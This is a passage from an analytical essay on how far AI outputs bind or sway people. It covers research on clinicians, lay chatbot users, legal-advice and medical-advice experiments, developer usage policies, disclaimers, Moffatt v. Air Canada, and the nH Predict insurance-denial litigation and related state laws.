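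Some evidence suggests that doctors expect the penalty. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that flags brain bleeds. Of these, 32.3 per cent felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar worries about psychiatric tools, for example if a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk and the doctor disagrees after talking to the patient.

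There is no evidence that the expectation changes what doctors do. That would take a study that counted the flags dismissed by radiologists with legal protection for reasoned overrides and by radiologists without it. Experiments like those of Agarwal and colleagues can't replace such a study, because nobody can sue over an answer in an experiment. In the embolism data, which come from real practice, radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, so they were plainly not treating them as binding.

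Legal advice could increase the pressure on doctors to follow AI advice. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer suggests that doctors should accept standard AI advice unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong, and should accept even non-standard advice when in doubt. He adds that a doctor with a strong contrary opinion should still act on that opinion, since doing so may prevent the harm. If a hospital adopted only his guidance on accepting AI advice as policy, it would go some way towards making that advice compulsory.

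### Doctors who discount the machine

Other evidence suggests that some doctors disregard AI too readily. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed summaries of a depressed patient's notes, with treatment recommendations, to 83 psychiatrists and trainees. Everyone saw the same material, but half believed AI had produced it and half believed the patient's psychiatrist had. On a five-point scale, correct recommendations averaged 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the psychiatrist's. Incorrect ones scored badly under either label (1.75 and 1.86).

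The psychiatrists also rated incorrect recommendations much lower than poor summaries, with averages of 1.80 and 2.95 respectively. Maslej and colleagues suggest that a bad recommendation could do more harm, or that it is easier to spot because psychiatrists know the treatment guidelines. Either explanation would give doctors a reason to examine a directive more closely than an assertion, the opposite of what the crisis-line experiment seemed to show.

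But doctors do not always act on the opinions they give in ratings like these. Maslej and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which psychiatrists rated wrong AI recommendations as less useful but still made worse treatment decisions after seeing them. In another experiment, almost a third of radiologists always followed wrong advice, whether they thought it came from a person or a machine.

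Radiologists in the brain-bleed survey also openly distrusted the AI. Only 2 of the 65 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed with them. Twelve thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. One wrote, "Please remove AI completely". Del Gaizo and colleagues did not count how many alerts these radiologists dismissed, and 20 of the radiologists admitted that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions.

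Distrust of this kind can be reasonable. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, 176 of 3,902 brain scans from an emergency department showed a bleed, or about 45 in every 1,000. At that rate, a tool that caught 90 per cent of bleeds and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of scans without one would raise about 41 correct flags and 96 false ones in every 1,000 scans. A radiologist would be right to dismiss most of its flags.

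The correct flags still matter, because in that comparison at least one of the three algorithms caught eight bleeds that both human readers had missed, and the false alarms were often easy to dismiss. A radiologist sees all the false flags, while a jury hears only about the flag in the lawsuit, which was correct. That may be why mock jurors became more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

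## Chatbots: health and legal advice given straight to the public

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually has no scan, no training and nobody to check the answer, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI flag can look at the scan again. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used general-purpose chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41 per cent of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of those who used AI for health advice wanted quick or immediate information, and 36 per cent felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately.

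These answers are purely advisory. Users don't have to justify ignoring one, and no jury will hold it against them if they do. If people follow a chatbot's answer, institutional pressure can't be the reason. But to weigh the answer as evidence, they need other information to compare it with, and most people who ask about a rash or an eviction notice have very little.

### Legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

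In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with UK residents. They wrote 18 short questions on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum, and had both UK lawyers and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answer them. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on the advice.

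| Experiment | Participants | Knew who wrote each answer | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', and the second experiment replicated this. Among those who knew the source, the difference was not significant. Knowing the source seems mainly to have made people more willing to act on the lawyers' advice. Average willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice was also slightly higher in the group that knew. The evidence that knowing the source had an effect is rather weak, though (p = 0.04, and a Bayesian analysis barely favoured one).

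In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT, they had a 59 per cent chance of ranking the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Some participants in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected which answers came from ChatGPT and preferred them anyway.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the ratings do not show that people trusted ChatGPT too much. Their published examples do show that the choice of adviser could matter. In one, the council has refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advises complying. The lawyer replies that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the house is listed or in a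 protected area, so the homeowner may be able to keep the metal fence. In another example, the questioner misnames a traffic law. ChatGPT repeats the wrong name, while the lawyer works out which Act the questioner probably means.

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, because clients can sue them for negligence, and that lawyers do not normally answer in one paragraph. The three lawyers worked unpaid, and one of them co-wrote the study. A lawyer would give a paying client a different response, including questions about the facts.

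Two related experiments suggest that people can be persuaded by an AI adviser without approving of it. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, asked people how strongly they supported granting parole or accepting an insanity plea, then asked again after showing them an argument. The same arguments were attributed to either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". In the first experiment, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinion by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. But in the insanity case, approval was lower for the AI adviser (49) than for the other adviser (59). The second experiment, with 211 people, had similar results, and the label affected moral trust far more than trust in the adviser's competence.

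Bigman and Gray's participants were judging the source of a decision when they said they did not want CompNet to decide on parole. People who read a chatbot's advice respond mostly to its content, so low approval ratings in surveys are a poor guide to whether they will act on it. In Aydin and Malle's first experiment, approval did not correlate with persuasion.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

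In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and generated new answers with a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. Four doctors judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56 per cent as high accuracy and 44 per cent as low. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

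Three hundred people took part, 100 in each of three experiments. In one, participants rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on validity and trustworthiness, while the low-accuracy answers scored about the same. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

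The title's claim that people "over trust" the AI depends on how bad the low-accuracy answers were. Doctors judged whether each answer was accurate by choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer with one yes and three maybes counted as low accuracy, so the group includes some answers that no doctor had called wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues later had other doctors rate AI and human answers without knowing the source, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy, while doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the doctors knew an AI had written them.

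The doctors' replies also set a low standard for comparison. They were quick forum posts, at least one full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. Still, the experiment gives fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that lay readers could not reliably tell the better AI answers from the worse ones.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), 802 American adults used one of Google's chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians' ratings of the chatbots were not significantly correlated with the participants' own. Barr interprets the two ratings as measuring complementary things, which may well be right, since a patient can judge whether a conversation was useful to her and a clinician can't. But the lack of correlation also means that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence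 that the medical advice was good.

### Accurate models, less accurate users

The most direct test of whether chatbots help people make medical decisions is a 2025 University of Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

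| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task, and were actually worse at naming the condition.

At naming a condition, the models alone scored more than 60 percentage points higher than people using them, so almost all of the failure arose in the conversation. At choosing the level of care, the gap was about 12 points, and the models alone were wrong more than four times in ten. Better communication would help a great deal with the first task but only somewhat with the second.

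The transcripts show that knowledge got lost because users often left out important details, and because models often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then left out of the final answer. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain in slightly different words. One was correctly advised to get emergency help, but the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Habgood-Coote describes advising as two people working on one person's problem, and much of a doctor's part in that is asking for details the patient did not think to mention.

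All three models date from the spring of 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full Oxford design with models from 2025 or 2026, though a registered trial that assigns lay people to DeepSeek or a search engine has a similar design. Most of the newer evidence tests models without users, which the Oxford study found misleading.

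That evidence is mixed. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. But results like these depend partly on how researchers present the cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same cases in natural wording and in an exam format, where the model must choose a single letter for how urgently to seek care even if it would normally ask a question first. The five models originally planned were 63.6 per cent accurate in the exam format and 70.1 per cent accurate in natural wording. GPT-5.3 Instant, which the researchers added later, scored 72.9 and 81.5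 per cent. These scores are higher than the 56.3 per cent in Oxford, although the cases differ too much for a strict comparison.

Barr's study used a recent chatbot with real users, but they were all preparing to see a doctor, so it did not test how people decide alone. One version worked through a structured sequence, gathering the patient's details, explaining what to expect and drawing up a prioritized list of questions. It helped people more than a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. This at least fits the idea that the Oxford users needed better interviewing more than they needed a more knowledgeable chatbot.

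### What patients took into the consulting room

The studies described so far measured ratings or answers to invented cases. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to real patients. In June 2025 a public hospital in Sichuan began offering a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. The experiment ran for a month and covered 11,666 completed visits. A doctor still made the final decision, but had only nine minutes on average, and patients who used the chatbot had already had something like a consultation with it.

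The chatbot's advice was more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It attached a caution to 69.7 per cent of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5 per cent of the time. Patients rarely raised either subject themselves. They mentioned medicines in 11.4 per cent of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9 per cent of its replies.

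Treatment shifted the same way. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of them had used the chatbot. If access affected only those users, it made them about 27 points less likely to receive a prescription (4.6 ÷ 0.17), which is a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Nearly all of the change occurred with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, so the advice seems to have worked through what patients said to their doctors.

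It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, and some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but Chen, Li and colleagues could not rule out that others were needed.

### What developers ask of their models and customers

Chen, Li and colleagues attribute this tendency to developers' fear of liability. A company can get into trouble if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas an unnecessary blood test costs the company nothing. They cite the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of its stated aims is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Under the spec, models should answer medical questions with information but not definitive advice, and direct users to licensed professionals. In mental health, they should not diagnose or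 recommend particular treatments.

In the terms of speech act theory, that is roughly a request to assert and not to direct. The Sichuan conversations show how hard this is to carry out. A chatbot that avoids saying "take this drug" and readily says "have this test" is still directing people, just towards the option that is safer for its developer. (The hospital used an adapted model from a start-up, so its behaviour is not direct evidence about ChatGPT.)

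Rules for customers are separate from rules for models. The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in October 2025 forbid people to use the company's services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, law, insurance, credit and essential government services. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI replied that its models' behaviour had not changed.

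Anthropic makes a similar division but asks something rather different of the model. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants Claude to have, encourages frank advice that fits the person's circumstances and warns against "defensive caution". The September 2025 version of its usage policy is much stricter with organisations that use Claude to advise the public or make decisions about them in areas such as law, healthcare and insurance. These organisations must disclose that they use AI, and "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it goes out.

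Under these rules, a law firm that sends clients Claude's advice on evictions needs a lawyer to check it first, but a tenant who asks Claude the same question directly can get a frank answer that no lawyer has seen. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since the firm's client believes a professional vouches for the advice and the tenant knows that none does. This reasoning holds only if the tenant does know that, and informing tenants is left largely to disclaimers.

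The policies also treat decisions differently from advice. OpenAI requires human review for any automated high-stakes decision in the listed areas, whether or not the decision would ordinarily require a licence. Neither company's policy depends on whether an output is a statement or an instruction.

### Disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sonali Sharma and colleagues put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 models to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The researchers counted statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions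 to see a doctor, so the figures do not show that models stopped referring people to professionals. Chen, Li and colleagues report that other audits find disclaimers and referrals are more common for more urgent questions, and that their frequency varies by developer.

The remaining warning is mostly a line at the bottom of the screen, which users may not act on. When Schneiders and colleagues looked in August 2024, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

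Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better. All 500 participants read the same five health conversations with GPT-5.2, with "AI can make mistakes" displayed below. Four of the five groups first went through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones.

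The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 against 3.97), although the difference was not significant. A warning can make someone more suspicious in general without helping her decide whether to believe a particular answer. People who already knew more about AI did report more confidence after seeing the cards. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship when lonely.

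These are self-reports, and the cards had an advantage over ordinary disclaimers because participants had to wait five seconds before responding to each one, then say how important it was. Every group saw some disclaimer, so the experiment cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

The Sichuan hospital's chatbot prominently reminded patients that it did not replace professional advice and that they should follow their doctor's recommendations. Prescriptions and tests still shifted. In a follow-up survey, patients with access to the chatbot said they were less likely to comply with their doctor's advice, but only 13 per cent of patients responded, so this is weak evidence. Every chatbot user saw the reminder, so the shift in prescriptions and tests might have been larger without it.

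### Air Canada's chatbot

Disclaimers also have a legal purpose. They are meant to make it harder for a user to claim that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a factual error made by the company's chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, did not allow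 applications after travel.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This broadly requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found all of these elements. A business owes its customers a duty to take reasonable care that what it tells them is accurate, and Air Canada had not done so with its chatbot. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer when deciding to fly at short notice.

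One of Air Canada's two main defences was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal therefore treated the statement as Air Canada's and did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything.

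Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. If a link to the right answer was not enough, a general warning about mistakes may not be either, since it is arguably less useful. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

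The chatbot did not decide whether Moffatt would get a refund, which it had no power to grant and Air Canada's staff later refused, and it did not order Moffatt to buy a ticket. It did tell Moffatt to apply within 90 days by filling in a form, but this instruction was harmful only because it implied something false about the policy. In Searle's terms, the chatbot's words were supposed to match the airline's rules, so the mismatch was a fault in the words. The tribunal left the rules as they were and ordered the airline to pay for the loss the mismatch had caused.

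This is why an assertion can have legal consequences without being binding. A refusal of a refund affects the customer whether or not she believes it, but a false statement about refunds affects her only if she acts on it. A misrepresentation claim therefore depends on whether she relied on the statement and whether that was reasonable. Moffatt would have had no claim if he had distrusted the message and paid the full fare anyway, because the statement would have caused no loss. By contrast, courts that review government decisions first ask whether there was a decision at all, as with an automated letter from the Australian tax office.

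The ruling does not bind other courts, and it applies only partly to general-purpose chatbots. Air Canada was describing its own policy to its own customer, and could easily have known the correct answer. A developer whose chatbot misjudges a headache knows nothing about the patient except what she types, and has usually told her to check with a professional. The patient would also have to prove that she stayed at home because of the answer, and that going to hospital would have made a difference. The first point may be difficult to prove, because people in the Oxford study often did not act on what the chatbot told them.

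## nH Predict: an insurer's estimate of how long a patient needs care

Unlike a chatbot's user, a nursing home patient can't ignore an estimate that her insurer relies on, and she may never see it. nH Predict, a tool from the American company naviHealth, estimates how long a person leaving hospital will need care elsewhere. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020.

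The dispute over nH Predict mostly concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, which is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more money if members use less care. Traditional Medicare usually reviews a nursing-home bill after the stay, but Medicare Advantage insurers often decide before or during the stay whether to pay.

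The Hospitalist and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth both describe nH Predict as a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with records of six million other patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. On Albright's scale, this estimate is a prediction.

### From an estimate to a denial letter

In June 2019 a patient named Walter entered a nursing facility, and nH Predict projected from "similar patients" that she would need 16.6 days there. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. Two days before she was denied further coverage, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria, according to records obtained by Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report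 by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, recounts her lawyer's statement that the denial came on her 17th day.

The denial letter, not the estimate itself, stopped payment for Walter's care. A case manager can compare the estimate with a patient's progress, and a medical director can weigh it in deciding whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. Once payment stops, the patient must leave the facility, pay for the care or appeal, and an appeal may come too late to prevent a gap in treatment.

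The letter is therefore a binding output, and in Searle's terms an assertion with the force of a declaration. It ends coverage on the ground that the patient no longer needs the care, which may be false. A forecast that she will probably be well enough by day 17 is much weaker evidence that she is than an examination that day. If three similar patients need 10, 15 and 25 days of care, the average of 16.7 days is accurate for the group, but stopping payment on day 17 would cut the third patient's care short by eight days.

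### Targets for staff

How binding the estimate was in practice depends on how freely naviHealth's staff could depart from it. Ars Technica, summarising documents obtained by STAT, reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, and narrowed this to 1 per cent in 2023. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

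For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the figure as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps offset a long stay with a short one. Even an overall target leaves little room. Suppose the projections average 16.6 days and are right on average, but individual patients' needs typically differ from them by about eight days. A case manager who gave 100 patients exactly the care they needed would still have about a five in six chance of missing the overall target.

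Medical directors were supposed to provide a check, but when employees argued that patients needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). If that was the usual practice, the estimate fails Habgood-Coote's test for advice, because people still had to follow it after showing that the reason behind it was bad. The estimate was still worded as an assertion, a number of days, but the target turned it into a directive to staff.

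The company rejects this account. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesman called the tool "a guide" that helps inform providers about the care a patient may need, and said coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. UnitedHealthcare responded similarly in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), adding that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

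Even if that is true, the estimate could be binding in effect, because a medical director can sign every denial and still follow the projection nearly every time. STAT's documents are good evidence that the targets existed. No court has yet ruled on the claims about how reviewers behaved, which depend more on employees' accounts.

### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care in post-hospital facilities in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 7.6 per cent in 2022. The rate rose most, in relative terms, for skilled nursing facilities, which are nursing homes that provide short-term rehabilitation.

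| Requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility that the insurer refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth in 2021, and the timing suggests that the change may have affected its refusal rate. But Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017 and refused a smaller share in 2022 than in 2019, while CVS refused the largest share throughout. Hiring naviHealth evidently doesn't produce a high refusal rate by itself, although the insurers may have used its services differently.

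The figures also cover requests for admission, whereas the staff targets concerned the length of stays that had already begun. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The Senate staff did not establish that nH Predict caused the rise, and called the data troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

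### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, and other patients and families later joined them. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) describes another family's allegation that the company repeatedly cut off coverage for an 82-year-old man recovering from a back fracture, who went home and died after a fall.

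The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege that a patient who won an appeal was soon denied again, and that the company paid the few claims that reached the last stages of appeal so that none would get to court.

Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case proceed in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Courts assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he made no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool. He excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeals process because, on their account, doing so would be futile and the delay could cause irreparable harm.

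The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because Medicare's standards already govern how insurers decide on coverage, and federal law displaces state rules on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without judging whether a denial was medically reasonable.

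The case may therefore depend on what counts as a doctor's decision. A doctor's signature is enough to satisfy the promise if it is read literally, but a stricter reading requires that the doctor could have reached a different answer. The stricter reading resembles European law on credit scores, under which it matters how heavily a lender relies on the score.

UnitedHealth asked the court to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians on the plaintiffs' own claims. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. These include training materials, projected savings, and performance reviews and pay data for care coordinators and medical directors (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The court denied access to the source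 code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines built into the tool (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

That division suits the contract claims fairly well. The code might show how nH Predict arrives at an estimate of 16.6 days, but personnel records could show what happened to a reviewer who allowed 20 days instead.

On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company wanted to add a filed-rate defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This doctrine broadly limits damages that would amount to second-guessing rates a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action moved to 14 October. In its rulings up to 1 September, the court had not certified a class or decided whether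 UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, because 90 per cent of the denials that patients or their providers challenged were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. By these figures, appeals have corrected fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials, and nearly all the others were never appealed.

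The HHS Office of Inspector General published better figures in June 2026, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the results for 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those. DistilINFO gives a reversal rate of 97 per cent for refusals by naviHealth, which handled about half of the requests.

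Out of every 100 refusals, patients and providers appealed 18 and won about 17. Nobody reviewed the other 82. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the error rate for all 100 was between 17 per cent (if all the unreviewed refusals were justified) and 99 per cent (if none were). The 95 per cent figure applies to all refusals only if the people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did. Their cases may have been weaker, since doctors are more likely to help with an appeal they expect to win. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal.

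A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The appeal may include records that the first reviewer didn't have, or the insurer may concede to avoid further expense. Insurers don't always concede, though. They reversed 43 per cent of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* notes that the inspector general concluded only that the very high reversal rate for nursing facilities shows that some patients had been refused necessary care.

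None of these percentages measures nH Predict's accuracy. Measuring it would require comparing the projected days with the days patients needed. The inspector general's figures also concern refused admissions, for which the insurer itself handles the first appeal, whereas an independent review organisation handles it when an insurer ends a stay early.

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An internal email described the aim as making the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the effort targeted cases likely to be appealed rather than wrongful denials in general. If an insurer corrected only the mistakes it expected patients to challenge, its appeal statistics would improve, but patients who never appeal would be no better off.

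### What the rules ask of the human reviewer

Medicare Advantage rules require an insurer to consider a patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending it. Someone must reassess the patient before the insurer sends a termination notice. If this guidance had applied in 2019, naviHealth would have needed evidence of Walter's condition around day 17, regardless of nH Predict's projection.

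The Senate staff objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should stop a prediction from influencing the person who does the reassessment. They recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools and that insurers' internal committees write rules to protect reviewers' independence. Their documents show why requiring a human to sign each refusal may not be enough. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that could approve a request or pass it to a reviewer, but could not refuse it, refusals still rose. The company said reviewers were now finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed. That may be right, but a rule that only humans may refuse care would not show whether it is.

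California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further for the health plans it covers. Software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The software also may not base its determination solely on group data, a restriction that closely fits a tool like nH Predict.

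Other states have since worded the duty differently. Texas forbids automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial for medical necessity individually, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing the complaint about naviHealth's reviewers, but an inspector would still need to know how often medical directors disagreed with the software and what consequences they faced for it. These state laws probably do little for patients like Lokken because, by Tunheim's reasoning, federal law displaces them in Medicare Advantage.

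Requiring a doctor to review denials also achieves little if the doctor hardly looks at them. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that a Cigna system let its doctors deny claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. In October 2026, they asked a California federal court to certify a class of three million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

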